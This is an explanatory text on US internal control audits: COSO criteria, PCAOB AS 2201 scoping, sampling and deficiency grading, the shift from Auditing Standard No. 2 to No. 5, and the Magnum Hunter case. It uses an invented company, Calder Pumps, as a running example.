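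This is a good argument against a compulsory list of controls, but it does not show that COSO's criteria are precise enough. The SEC conceded that managers, lacking detailed guidance of their own, had largely taken their methods from the standard written for auditors. The advisory committee wanted to exempt some small companies, fully or partly, until someone developed a framework suited to them. In Canada, the accountants' institute had also required a suitable framework to be understandable enough that users do not interpret it in significantly different ways. COSO's principle on integrity would have trouble passing a strict version of that test.

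The 2013 principles probably helped more with completeness than with consistency. A manager who works through all 17 is unlikely to forget about fraud or technology, but still has to decide how much control is enough. None of the studies of the revision had two audit teams judge the same company independently, which would be the most direct way to measure consistency.

Critics can also point out that the professions that use the framework wrote it. The accounting firm PwC wrote the 2013 edition. Of the fifteen members of that edition's advisory council, five were partners at large audit firms, which earn fees from control audits, and none represented investors. Vague criteria can benefit these firms by making an auditor's judgment harder to challenge.

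But COSO's sponsors do not all have the same interests. Financial executives, whose companies pay for the audits, have reason to resist unnecessary work, and the Institute of Management Accountants was willing to criticize the process publicly. COSO also invited public comment, and officials from the SEC, the PCAOB, the FDIC and the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) observed the council's work. These safeguards make it less likely that one profession wrote the criteria to suit itself, though investors, for whom the reports are meant, had no seat on the council.

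## How does an auditor choose and test controls?

A large company can have thousands of controls, and the COSO framework doesn't specify which ones an auditor should test. Under the *top-down approach* in the PCAOB's AS 2201, the auditor starts with the financial statements, identifies where they could be materially wrong, and works down to the controls that should stop those errors. The auditor can ignore a control if its failure would create no reasonable possibility of a material error.

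Calder Pumps, an invented company, will serve as an example. Calder earns $80 million a year before tax, and its fiscal year ends on December 31. It has three subsidiaries, and each keeps its own books:

- Calder Manufacturing makes the pumps and sells all of them to Calder Sales, for about $30 million a month.
- Calder Sales sells the pumps to outside customers for $600 million a year.
- Calder Repairs is a small workshop with annual revenue of $2 million and assets of $1 million.

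When Calder's head office combines the three sets of books, it has to remove the internal sales, or it would count the sale of each pump twice. Every month an accountant at head office therefore compares what Calder Sales has recorded as owing to Calder Manufacturing with what Calder Manufacturing has recorded as due, and investigates any difference. This reconciliation is one of the controls the auditor may test.

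### Setting materiality

The auditor first decides how large an error, in dollars, would matter. The US Supreme Court has held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* requires auditors to turn this idea into a specific amount, considering the company's earnings and other relevant factors. The PCAOB sets no percentage, but auditors commonly start from 5% of pre-tax income, which is $4 million for Calder. They use the same figure for the controls as for the accounts.

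Several smaller errors could add up to $4 million, so the auditor uses a lower amount, called *tolerable misstatement*, to plan her work on individual accounts. For Calder she might choose $3 million. She may set an even lower figure for sensitive items. For example, investors might care about a $500,000 contract with a firm owned by the chief executive's brother, although they would ignore a $500,000 error in the value of spare parts.

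The choice of materiality strongly affects the rest of the audit. If Calder's profit fell to $20 million, the same 5% would set materiality at $1 million, and the auditor would have to examine accounts and controls she could previously leave out, even though the company's operations had not changed.

### Company-wide controls

Next the auditor looks at what the PCAOB calls *entity-level controls*, which operate across the whole company. She must always evaluate both the control environment, including the integrity of top management, and the process for closing the books and preparing the accounts. She must also test any other entity-level controls that are important to her conclusion.

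The more precise these controls are, the less the auditor may need to test more detailed ones. Suppose Calder's chief financial officer compares each subsidiary's monthly profit with its budget and asks about any gap above $10 million. This review could miss a $4 million error, so the auditor can't rely on it alone, though it may justify somewhat less testing of other controls. If he instead followed up every gap above $200,000, product by product, the review might be precise enough to fully address some risks, and the auditor wouldn't need to test any other controls over them.

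She also considers how senior managers could get around the controls. The PCAOB tells her to look at controls over late or unusual accounting entries, dealings with related parties, major estimates, and the pressures that might lead managers to falsify results. Such controls should stop false entries like WorldCom's.

### Which accounts, and what could be wrong with them?

The auditor then identifies the *significant accounts*, those that could reasonably contain a material misstatement. She makes this judgment as if the company had no controls. Otherwise she might skip an account because its controls looked good, without testing them. She considers the account's size, complexity and number of transactions, as well as recent changes and the opportunity for fraud. The PCAOB tells auditors to presume a risk of fraud in revenue.

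For each significant account, she considers the claims that managers implicitly make by publishing the figure, which auditors call *assertions*. When Calder reports that customers owe it $75 million, it claims that:

- the debts exist and the sales behind them took place (*existence or occurrence*);
- it has left nothing out (*completeness*);
- the amounts are right, after allowing for customers who won't pay (*valuation or allocation*);
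- the debts belong to Calder (*rights and obligations*);
- the accounts describe them properly (*presentation and disclosure*).

A control may protect one of these claims but not another. If a clerk checks every recorded invoice against a shipping record, she should catch a sale that never happened, but she would miss a shipment that nobody invoiced, because there is no invoice for her to check. To find that error, she would have to start from the shipping records and look for the matching invoices.

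The auditor's decisions for Calder might look like this:

| Item | Amount | Test the controls? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to customers | $600 million a year | Yes | The amount is large, and the auditor presumes a risk of fraud. |
| Balance between Calder Manufacturing and Calder Sales | About $30 million at month-end | Yes | One missed or late entry could exceed $4 million. |
| Inventory | $90 million | Yes | Staff must count the pumps and estimate what unsold ones are worth. |
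| Prepaid insurance | $600,000 | No | The account is simple and far below $4 million. |
| Calder Repairs | $2 million revenue, $1 million assets | No | Its recorded figures are too small to cause a material error. |

The internal balance is in scope even though it should disappear from the combined accounts. Suppose that on December 30 Calder Manufacturing ships pumps that cost $5 million to make and removes them from its inventory, but Calder Sales doesn't record their arrival until January. Neither company's books include the pumps on December 31, so the group's inventory is $5 million too low. The reconciliation should reveal this, because Calder Manufacturing's books would show a debt owed by Calder Sales that Calder Sales hasn't recorded.

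The Calder Repairs workshop can't overstate its $2 million of revenue by more than $2 million, but it could have debts much larger than anything in its books. Before leaving it out, the auditor would want to know that its manager cannot borrow money or sign large contracts. She must also consider whether the same risk exists elsewhere in the group, a factor listed in the PCAOB's planning standard, *AS 2101*. If Calder had thirty such workshops using the same billing software, a single fault could produce a material error across all of them. If Calder Repairs held the group's foreign currency contracts, the auditor would test the controls over those contracts and could still ignore the rest of the workshop.

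### Following a transaction

An auditor usually performs a *walkthrough* to find out where errors could enter the accounts. She follows one transaction from its start until it reaches the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. The PCAOB does not require walkthroughs but says they are frequently the most effective method. The auditor has to do this work herself or supervise the people who help her, because it takes a lot of judgment.

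At Calder, the auditor might follow one shipment of pumps from Calder Manufacturing to Calder Sales. She would read the order and the shipping document, find the entry in each subsidiary's books, see how the head office accountant reconciled the two balances that month, and check how head office removed the internal sale from the group's accounts. At each important step, she would ask the employee what the procedures require. She would also ask about other cases, such as what happens when the two balances disagree.

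Suppose the accountant says she usually leaves differences until the following month, because most of them come from pumps in transit and resolve on their own. In March this does little harm to the annual accounts, but in December it would leave the $5 million error uncorrected. The auditor probably wouldn't have found this habit in Calder's written procedures.

### Selecting the controls

For each relevant assertion, the auditor tests enough controls to address the risk and can leave out the rest. Calder's software may also flag any internal invoice that only one of the two subsidiaries has recorded. If the monthly reconciliation would catch the same errors, she can test the reconciliation alone. The choice does not depend on whether a control is preventive or detective.

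But the reconciliation depends on software. The accountant works from a report that lists the balance in each subsidiary's books, and if the report leaves out entries made after the 28th of the month, the two balances could agree while both are wrong. The auditor therefore also tests Calder's *IT general controls*, which cover changes to programs, access to programs and data, and computer operations. If a programmer can change the report without anyone's approval, its accuracy in March is poor evidence of its accuracy in December. A weakness in these controls can undermine many others, because most modern accounting controls use the same few systems.

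Good general controls, on the other hand, can save the auditor a lot of work. A fully automated control isn't subject to human lapses. If the general controls are effective and the auditor confirms that the program has not changed since she last tested it, the PCAOB lets her conclude that the automated control still works without repeating last year's tests. This approach, called *benchmarking*, suits purchased software whose code the customer cannot alter. She still has to repeat the full test from time to time, because an unchanged program can stop working when the data change. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed for a file that contains only positive amounts fails once the company starts to record credits there.

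The PCAOB's recent amendments on audit evidence (Federal Register, 2024) put more emphasis on controls over IT and specify how auditors should evaluate outside information that a company gives them in electronic form, such as a customer's order. The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so Calder's 2026 audit would be its first under the new rules.

### Testing design and operation

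The auditor tests the design and operation of each control she has chosen. A control has *design effectiveness* if it would prevent or detect material errors when a competent person with the necessary authority performs it as intended. Suppose Calder tells its accountant to investigate only differences above $5 million. The accountant could follow this instruction perfectly every month and still let a $4 million error through, so the design is inadequate. If the limit is $100,000, the design is probably good enough, provided someone also checks what the smaller differences add up to. A walkthrough normally gives the auditor enough evidence about design.

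*Operating effectiveness* is whether the employee actually performed the control as designed, and had the authority and competence to do so. The PCAOB ranks four types of evidence, shown here from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What the auditor does at Calder | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | She asks the accountant how she reconciles the balances. | The accountant may describe the official procedure and not her own. |
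| Observation | She watches the accountant do the October reconciliation. | People tend to be more careful when an auditor is watching. |
| Inspection | She reads completed reconciliations, with the notes and documents that explain each difference. | A signature doesn't prove that anyone checked the figures. |
| Reperformance | She takes the balances from both sets of books, does the reconciliation again and compares the results. | It takes the most time and covers only the months she chooses. |

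The auditor can't rely on inquiry alone. But some controls, such as the example that top managers set, leave few documents to inspect and nothing to reperform, so stronger evidence isn't always available.

How much evidence the auditor needs depends on the risk that the control has failed and the harm that would follow. She would test the reconciliation more heavily if a new employee had taken it over, if past accounts had errors in the internal balances, or if explaining the differences took a lot of judgment. For Calder, she might reperform three of the twelve monthly reconciliations, including December's. She generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than to conclude that it works.

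### How much can a sample show?

When staff perform a control more often, auditors usually test a sample. Suppose a supervisor at Calder Sales compares the previous day's invoices with the shipping records every working day, or about 250 times a year. The auditor picks 25 of those days at random, reperforms the comparison for each, and finds that the supervisor did it properly every time.

If the supervisor actually fails on a fraction *p* of all days, the chance that a randomly chosen day is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 25 are fine is (1 − *p*)²⁵. When *p* is 8.8%, this is 0.912²⁵, or about 0.10. So a supervisor who failed on almost 9% of days, or about 22 days a year, would still have a one in ten chance of passing the test. The auditor can say with 90% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 9%. Her best estimate is still zero, as she found no failures.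 (The formula assumes a very large number of days to choose from. With only 250, the limit is slightly lower.)

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after samples of other sizes:

| Tests, all passed | Limit at 90% confidence | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9.9% | 12.7% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 59 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 230 | 1.0% | 1.3% |

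The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, does not set a sample size. It suggests that an auditor might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or less when relying heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when there is other evidence. In its example, 60 tests with no failures are enough to support a 5% limit, but 60 tests with two failures may not be.

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts at six large international firms. The five firms that gave figures typically planned for no failures and tolerated a failure rate of 5% to 10%, mostly at 90% to 95% confidence. These policies imply samples of 22 to 59. One firm might therefore test more than twice as many instances of the same control as another, and investors couldn't tell from the published opinion. The firms' other procedures may make up for some of the difference.

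The calculation also assumes that the auditor chooses the days at random. Five of the six firms allowed "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without any system, and only one of those five said it required a larger sample when auditors did this. Haphazard selection is hard to justify, because random selection takes a few seconds in a spreadsheet and Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that auditors may struggle to choose unbiased samples without it.

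### Why accountants accept the uncertainty

Accountants accept a possible failure rate of 9% mainly because a missed check does not necessarily mean an error in the accounts. Calder Sales issues about $2.4 million of invoices a day, so 22 missed checks would leave about $53 million of invoices unchecked. About 8% of that amount would have to be wrong in the same direction for the accounts to be materially wrong. The PCAOB says more generally that errors normally occur at a lower rate than the control failures that produce them.

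The sample is also only part of the evidence, because the auditor tests the sales figures directly too. Her opinion covers Calder's controls as a whole, so she doesn't need to be equally sure about each one. Doubling the sample to 50 would lower the limit only to 4.5%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 230 tests for a control that staff perform thousands of times a year. If an auditor ran that many tests on every control she checked, the cost would probably exceed the benefit to investors.

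This reasoning is convincing for random lapses, such as days when the supervisor was ill. It is much weaker for deliberate ones, because someone who wants to record a false sale will try to make sure nobody checks the invoices that day. Companies that record sales early also tend to do it just before year-end. A random sample of 25 days out of 250 has a 59% chance of including none of the last five working days, so the auditor should test those days separately.

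If the auditor finds one failure among the 25, the upper limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence rises from about 9% to almost 15%. She can test more days, look for another control that would catch the same errors, or conclude that the control is ineffective and test the sales figures more heavily. Two firms in the survey said they might double the sample and accept the control if they found no further failures. One failure in 50 tests would lower the limit to about 7.6%. But this policy makes the test easier to pass. A supervisor who fails on 8.8% of days would pass about 12% of the time, compared with 10% under the original test. Another firm said it typically does not extend its samples because it would probably find more failures.

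A control doesn't have to be perfect to count as effective, and the auditor also considers why it failed. A check that the supervisor forgot is less worrying than one that a manager told her to skip. (How auditors grade a failed control is a separate question.)

### Updating the tests to year-end

The opinion concerns the controls on December 31, so an auditor who tests Calder's daily invoice check in September has to decide how much more evidence she needs for the last three months. Auditors call this *roll-forward* work.

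For a simple control that passed its tests and has not changed, asking the staff may be enough. Inquiry alone is otherwise insufficient, but in this limited case the auditor already has stronger evidence from September. If Calder replaced its invoicing software in November, she would need to test the control again. She would also wait for the December reconciliation, which the accountant performs in January, because it matters most to the annual accounts. Before signing her report, she asks whether anything since December 31 might significantly affect the controls.

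In later years, the auditor can use what she learned in earlier audits to reduce her testing of controls that have worked well and have not changed. But the PCAOB tells her to vary the timing and type of her tests so that staff cannot predict them. If she always tested invoices from September, the supervisor could learn to take extra care only with those.

### Using other people's work

The auditor can use the work of Calder's internal auditors, other employees, or outside consultants who work for management or the audit committee, instead of doing every test herself. She first has to assess their competence and objectivity, and she can't use the work of anyone who is poor on either. The accountant who performs the reconciliation knows it best, but she isn't objective about her own work, so her test of it would be of little use. An internal auditor who reports to the audit committee is a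 better choice.

The riskier the control, the more of the testing the auditor has to do herself. At Calder, she might rely on internal auditors for much of the work on routine purchases but test the controls over unusual year-end entries herself.

Many companies also pay outside firms to run part of their accounting, such as payroll. If Calder does this, the payroll firm's controls become part of Calder's own system. The auditor usually doesn't visit the payroll firm, but she can get a report from its auditor. A report that only describes the controls, without testing them, is no evidence that they work. She also has to check the period the report covers. If the tests ended in June, she must ask Calder's managers what has changed since then, and she may need more evidence. The report may also assume that Calder carries out certain checks itself, such as confirming that everyone on the payroll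 is an employee. If so, she has to find out whether Calder does them.

### What changes on December 15, 2026

The PCAOB has amended one paragraph of AS 2201 on planning and added a new one at the end, both effective December 15, 2026. The auditor will still choose and test controls as described above. The larger change concerns what happens when an audit firm discovers that its own work was inadequate.

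The PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which takes effect on the same day, applies when a firm finds after issuing its report that it did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts or the controls. If investors are still relying on the report, the firm must obtain the missing evidence or act to prevent further reliance. For example, if Calder's auditor learned in May that her team had never tested the IT general controls behind the reconciliation report, she would have to obtain the missing evidence, even if nobody had found an error in Calder's accounts. The new standard was due to take effect a year earlier, but the PCAOB (2025) postponed it together with its new quality control rules for audit firms.

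## Why was the first audit standard replaced after three years?

The PCAOB replaced its first standard for control audits, Auditing Standard No. 2, because the audits cost more than expected and auditors spent much of their effort on controls that posed little risk. The standard took effect for fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2004, and Auditing Standard No. 5, now numbered AS 2201, replaced it exactly three years later. In the intervening years, companies, auditors and regulators argued about whether the standard or the auditors applying it had caused the extra work, and the record suggests that both did.

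### What No. 2 required

The PCAOB deliberately chose firm wording. In 2004 it noted that an expert panel had recommended "clear, concise and definitive imperatives" for auditors, and that an international group of securities regulators had warned against language that might encourage shortcuts. This was an understandable priority soon after Enron and WorldCom.

Auditing Standard No. 2, reproduced in full in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), required the auditor to obtain evidence every year about the controls over all relevant assertions in all significant accounts. An account could be significant because of its size alone. Suppose that Calder Pumps, the invented company, owns factory buildings worth $50 million and rarely buys or sells one. When auditing the accounts, the auditor could check the few transactions directly and ignore the controls.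 For the internal control audit, she also had to test the controls over the buildings, although little could go wrong. The standard used fixed assets to illustrate this difference between the two audits.

She also had to perform a walkthrough for each major class of transactions. If Calder sold many pumps through both sales staff and a website, she had to follow a sale of each kind from start to finish, and she could not delegate the work.

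For companies with many locations, an appendix to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* also required the auditor to test controls over "a large portion" of the company's operations or financial position. At a retailer with 150 similar shops, the auditor might have had to visit dozens, even if head office supervised them all closely.

The auditor could use tests by internal auditors and other employees, but her own work had to provide the "principal evidence" for her opinion. The standard didn't specify what percentage of the evidence that required. According to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The New Order Of SOX Compliance*, auditors were reluctant to use other people's work because they worried about showing that they had met this requirement.

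Finally, No. 2 required auditors to give an opinion on management's assessment as well as on the controls, which could produce odd results. If Calder's managers reported that their controls were ineffective and the auditor agreed, she would give a clean opinion on their assessment and an adverse opinion on the controls.

The standard left auditors some room for judgment, but many made little use of it. Auditors did not have to test every control, and when two controls did the same job, they could test just one. For simple, low-risk work such as calculating depreciation, they could rely on other people's tests to a large extent, "perhaps entirely."

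### Why auditors tested so much

The first results emerged at the *Roundtable Discussion on Implementation of Internal Control Reporting Provisions* (2005), which the SEC held with the PCAOB that April. William McDonough, the PCAOB's chairman, said he was hearing that some auditors applied the same checklist to every client, however simple the company. Mondaq's *Overview of Roundtable* reports complaints that auditors spent too much time on unimportant weaknesses and often repeated tests the company had already done.

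One firm had found about 63,000 control deficiencies at 225 clients, or 280 per company. Samuel DiPiazza, the head of PwC, cited similar figures for his firm's clients as evidence that companies had neglected their controls. But only about 8% of the companies that had reported by the end of March 2005 disclosed a material weakness, so most of the 63,000 deficiencies were probably minor. Companies corrected them, which must have done some good, but the audits were an expensive way to find minor faults, since even No. 2 didn't require auditors to search for anything less severe than a material weakness.

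McDonough also warned against taking every complaint at face value. He said some companies were objecting to good auditors who had put pressure on poor financial reporting.

Auditors had reason to be cautious because they had a new inspector, the PCAOB. It planned to start inspecting control audits in May 2005, after the firms had finished most of the first year's work, so they had to guess what inspectors would accept. At first, a firm could expect more trouble for testing too little than for testing too much. DiPiazza described a profession struggling with the change from regulating itself to being regulated. A year later, at the second roundtable, the PCAOB's acting chairman, Bill Gradison, acknowledged the complaint that inspections had led auditors to do unnecessary work, and said inspectors would now also check whether audits were efficient (SEC, 2006).

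Fear of liability probably also pushed auditors to do extra testing. Arthur Andersen had stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing the Enron investigation. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The surviving firms could bill clients for extra tests but could be sued if they missed a weakness. It is hard to tell how much of the extra testing came from fear of lawsuits rather than fear of inspectors.

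Managers also did more than they needed to, because they had no detailed guidance from the SEC and largely followed Auditing Standard No. 2. The standard made it risky for them to do less. The auditor had to evaluate management's process, including whether managers had assessed the controls over every relevant assertion in every significant account. Poor documentation of those controls was itself a deficiency. If managers did not support their assessment with enough evidence, the auditor had to decline to give an opinion. Managers also could not rely on the auditor's tests, so managers and auditors often tested the same controls.

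### From guidance to a new standard

The regulators first tried to solve the problem without changing the rules. On May 16, 2005, the PCAOB and the SEC's staff issued guidance telling auditors and managers to use a top-down approach and avoid what Mondaq's *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Guidance From the SEC and PCAOB* calls a "one-size fits all, check-the-box approach."

The guidance had some effect, but not enough. Treasury & Risk's *SEC Approves PCAOB Auditing Standard 5* (2007) estimated that perhaps 10% of large companies had pushed for a risk-based approach before the standard changed, and reported that many of their auditors had refused. The estimate is rough and comes from a trade magazine, but the auditors' reluctance makes sense because an inspector could hold them to the standard's requirements, whatever the regulators had said about flexibility.

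A week after the May 2006 roundtable, the PCAOB announced that it would amend No. 2. It proposed a replacement in December, received 175 comment letters, and adopted No. 5 on May 24, 2007. The SEC approved it on July 25 (PCAOB, 2007).

### How the two standards differ

The table lists the main changes and the reasons given in the release that accompanied the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007).

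| Subject | No. 2 (2004) | No. 5 (2007) | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | One on management's assessment and one on the controls | One on the controls | The opinion on the assessment was redundant and confused people about the scope of the audit. |
| Management's process | The auditor evaluates it. | No evaluation required | No. 2 had become the managers' guidebook. |
| Walkthroughs | At least one for each major class of transactions | The auditor must understand where errors could arise, by a walkthrough or other means. | Some auditors did walkthroughs to satisfy the rule and missed their purpose. |
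| Multiple locations | Tests must cover a large portion of the company. | The auditor chooses locations by their risk of material error. | Testing should follow risk. |
| Other people's work | The auditor's own work must be the principal evidence. | The auditor can use more of it where risk is lower. | The PCAOB wanted auditors to make more use of competent, objective people. |
| Earlier audits | Sufficient new evidence on all relevant assertions every year | Tests every year, but fewer where risk is low and nothing has changed | Auditors should benefit from what they already know. |
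| Materiality | Some auditors looked for smaller errors than in the audit of the accounts. | The same measures apply to both audits. | The PCAOB wanted to correct this reading of No. 2. |
| Likelihood of error in a material weakness | "More than remote" | "Reasonable possibility" | The threshold is the same, but some people had read the old wording as much stricter. |

Many companies also wanted auditors to test at least the low-risk controls in rotation, skipping some each year. Many investors opposed this, and the PCAOB agreed with them. Tests of controls are only part of the evidence in an audit of the accounts, but they are the only evidence for an opinion on controls. An unchanged design also doesn't show that employees still perform a control properly.

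The PCAOB had trouble setting an upper limit on the work. Its draft told auditors to test "only those controls that are important" to their conclusion. Commenters pointed out that an auditor who tested one control too many would break the rules, and the PCAOB removed the sentence. No. 5 therefore allows auditors to do less work but does not prohibit extra work. Some commenters predicted that auditors would not change their approach until they saw inspectors change theirs.

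A more serious objection was that auditors might judge risk badly. Several commenters said that auditors had often failed to apply a risk-based approach in financial statement audits. The PCAOB replied that early audits under No. 2 had shown that auditors who paid too little attention to risk could overlook the areas most likely to contain a material error. This is a good criticism of No. 2, but it doesn't show that auditors would judge risk well under No. 5. The PCAOB partly conceded the point by promising to review its existing standards on risk assessment.

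### The SEC's guidance for managers

In June 2007 the SEC finally gave managers their own guidance, *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007). Its two principles are that managers should evaluate whether their controls adequately address the risk of a material error in the accounts, and that they should gather more evidence about the controls where that risk is higher.

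Under the first principle, managers need not identify every control or document every process. If one company-wide control adequately addresses a risk, they do not have to evaluate other controls for that risk. Many companies had previously tried to evaluate every possible control, according to an article published by the Federalist Society.

The second principle lets managers use evidence that an auditor could not. Calder's purchasing manager works beside the people who approve routine orders and sees every day whether they follow the rules. In a low-risk area, this daily contact can count as evidence, and so can an employee's assessment of her own work. The auditor visits only occasionally and must be independent, so she has to inspect documents or perform other tests. The SEC therefore said that managers and auditors could test in different ways.

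The guidance is voluntary, but a company that follows it satisfies the SEC's rule on management's evaluation. The SEC expected the evaluation to take less work after the first year, since managers would only need to update their records of risks and controls.

### Better controls or weaker audits?

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told a House committee that the new guidance and the new standard would lower costs for small companies, Accounting Today reported. The effect of the new standard, No. 5, is difficult to isolate because auditors and managers got new rules in the same year, inspectors had changed their approach in 2006, and companies had already paid the one-time costs of documenting their controls. Audit fees or hours could have fallen after 2007 even under the old standard.

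The number of companies reporting ineffective controls was already falling before Auditing Standard No. 5. Cox told the 2006 roundtable that almost 16% of about 3,900 companies had reported ineffective controls in the first year. In the second year, 7% of the roughly 3,000 companies that had reported by April 25, 2006 did so. The number of material weaknesses fell from about 1,500 to about 400.

The drop from 16% to 7% exaggerates the improvement, because the first figure covers the whole year and the second leaves out companies that reported late. Late reporters had far more problems in the first year. About 8% of the roughly 2,500 companies that had filed by March 31, 2005 reported material weaknesses. For the final figure to reach 16% of 3,900, roughly 30% of the remaining 1,400 must have done so. It is therefore fairer to compare 8% with 7%, although the two groups still differ because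 the SEC had given some companies extra time in the first year.

The main argument that controls improved is that companies fixed many faults. Barbara Franklin, who chaired a company's audit committee, told the 2006 roundtable that controls were generally more effective in the second year and that auditors had become better at focusing on risk. She thought the balance of costs and benefits had improved but still wasn't right.

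The other explanation for the fall in adverse opinions is that auditors looked less hard. This is a greater concern after 2007, when No. 5 allowed them to test less. PCAOB inspectors later found serious faults in many control audits. Even if the definition of a material weakness had not changed in substance, auditors who had read "more than remote" too strictly would report fewer weaknesses under No. 5. The PCAOB considered that a correction, but an investor counting adverse opinions could not distinguish it from an improvement in controls.

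Some commenters on No. 5 told the PCAOB that auditors often identified a material weakness only after finding a material error in the accounts. If so, the number of adverse opinions depended less on how many controls auditors tested than on how many errors they found, and testing fewer controls might barely change that number. But an adverse opinion prompted by an error comes too late to give early warning. The PCAOB hoped No. 5 would help auditors find more weaknesses before they led to errors. If it did, adverse opinions could have become more common even as controls improved.

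## When does a control failure count as a material weakness?

An auditor who finds a failed control has to decide how serious the failure is, and her decision largely determines whether investors hear about it. The PCAOB's AS 2201 has three grades:

| Grade | Test | Whom the auditor tells in writing | Must the company publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff, in their normal work, prevent or detect misstatements in time. | Management | No |
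| Significant deficiency | One or more deficiencies are less severe than a material weakness but important enough to merit attention from those who oversee financial reporting. | Management and the audit committee | No |
| Material weakness | One or more deficiencies leave a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement of its annual or quarterly accounts in time. | Management and the audit committee | Yes, if it exists at year-end |

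The auditor has to grade every deficiency she knows about.

### Likelihood and size

The auditor grades a deficiency by how likely it is to let a misstatement through and how large that misstatement could be. Under AS 2201, the deficiency is just as severe even if the company had no misstatement that year.

The auditor has to decide whether an error big enough to be material is reasonably possible. An error is more likely if the account depends on estimates, if the assets are easy to steal, or if other controls rely on the one that failed. She does not have to express the likelihood as a percentage. To judge the possible size, she looks at the amounts exposed to the failure and the current and expected volume of transactions. Small errors are usually more likely than large ones, so a weak control over a $50 million account doesn't necessarily make a $50 million error reasonably possible.

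### Grading Calder's missed reconciliations

At Calder Pumps, the invented company, materiality is $4 million, and an accountant at head office is supposed to reconcile the balances between Calder Manufacturing and Calder Sales every month. Suppose she left in September and nobody did the reconciliations for October, November or December. The auditor reads the earlier reconciliations and finds that the two balances often disagreed, usually because one subsidiary had not yet recorded a shipment. The gap occasionally reached $6 million, so an error of up to $6 million could remain in the accounts.

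If Calder has no other safeguard, this is a material weakness, because the possible error is larger than $4 million and gaps of that size have occurred before. Even if the auditor reconciled the December balances herself and found that they agreed to the dollar, it would still be a material weakness, because her work is not part of Calder's controls.

Now suppose the group controller compares the two totals before the books close each month, and reliably finds and corrects any error above $1 million. This review is a *compensating control*, which limits the harm when another control fails. It reduces the severity of a deficiency only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. The auditor also needs evidence that the controller did the review in those three months. If he did, an error of about $1 million could still get through, but not one of $4 million.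 In that case, the missed reconciliations are not a material weakness on their own. They are probably a significant deficiency, because a monthly control lapsed for a quarter of the year and nobody took it over, though another auditor could reasonably grade them lower.

| Other safeguard at Calder | Largest error that could get through | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | Material weakness |
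| A review that catches errors above $5 million | $5 million | Material weakness |
| A review that catches errors above $1 million | $1 million | Significant deficiency |
| The $1 million review, but careless stock counts could also misstate inventory by $3.5 million | $4.5 million in total | Possibly a material weakness |

In the last case, neither deficiency could produce a material error alone. But unrecorded shipments and careless counts both affect inventory, and the auditor must evaluate deficiencies together when they affect the same account, assertion or component of internal control. Adding the two maximum errors probably overstates the risk, because both errors would have to be near their limits and in the same direction. Dismissing each deficiency because its maximum error is below $4 million would be a worse mistake.

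The definition also covers quarterly accounts, in which smaller errors can matter. Calder earns about $20 million before tax in a typical quarter, and 5% of that is $1 million. A review that caught only errors above $3 million might therefore be too imprecise, even though $3 million is below materiality for the year.

The advertising group Interpublic had a similar problem and disclosed a material weakness for 2003 in how it processed and monitored transactions between its own companies (Ge and McVay, 2005, *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*).

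### Four warning signs

AS 2201 lists four indicators of a material weakness:

- fraud of any size by senior managers;
- a restatement, in which the company corrects a material misstatement in accounts it has already published;
- a material misstatement in this year's accounts that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed;
- ineffective oversight of financial reporting by the audit committee.

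An auditor who finds an indicator of material weakness, such as a restatement or a fraud by senior management, still has to use judgment. A restatement may correct an error from a system the company has since replaced, in which case the weakness may no longer exist. Small frauds matter because a chief executive who falsifies a $3,000 expense claim has shown he is willing to get around controls, and he might do the same with $30 million of sales.

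The auditor also treats a deficiency as an indicator of material weakness if it might keep a prudent official from having reasonable assurance that the company's records are good enough to prepare financial statements.

Three of the four listed indicators involve an error or fraud that has already happened. An error is good evidence of a weak control, but finding no errors is much poorer evidence that a control is strong. People who grade deficiencies sometimes overlook this difference, as they did at Magnum Hunter Resources, a Texas oil and gas company.

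Magnum Hunter's annual revenue grew from $6 million to more than $100 million between 2009 and 2011, largely through acquisitions, and its accountants could not keep up. The SEC's enforcement order *In the Matter of Ronald D. Ormand* (2016) describes what followed. In November 2011 the company stopped its standard monthly closing of the books. Its records indicated that the chief accounting officer signed off on a quarterly report five days after the company had filed it. A consultant warned that the potential for error presented "substantial risk." The outside audit partner told the audit committee that the company lacked adequate internal control because of its staffing.

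Both men nevertheless classified the staff shortage as a significant deficiency, and Magnum Hunter's chief financial officer and chief accounting officer accepted that classification. The audit partner and the two executives relied partly on the fact that nobody had found a material error. The company told investors that its controls were effective.

### From "more than remote" to "reasonable possibility"

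Auditing Standard No. 2, reproduced in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), defined a material weakness by "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement. The 2007 standard has "a reasonable possibility" instead. Both phrases depend on an older accounting rule about uncertain losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit, which divides future events into three groups:

- *remote*, when the chance is slight;
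- *reasonably possible*, when the chance is more than remote but less than likely;
- *probable*, when the event is likely.

"More than remote" covers the second and third groups, and the PCAOB defines "reasonable possibility" to cover the same two. The new wording therefore made the threshold neither different nor more precise. If Calder's auditor considers a one in twenty chance slight and a colleague does not, they can grade the same failure differently under either standard.

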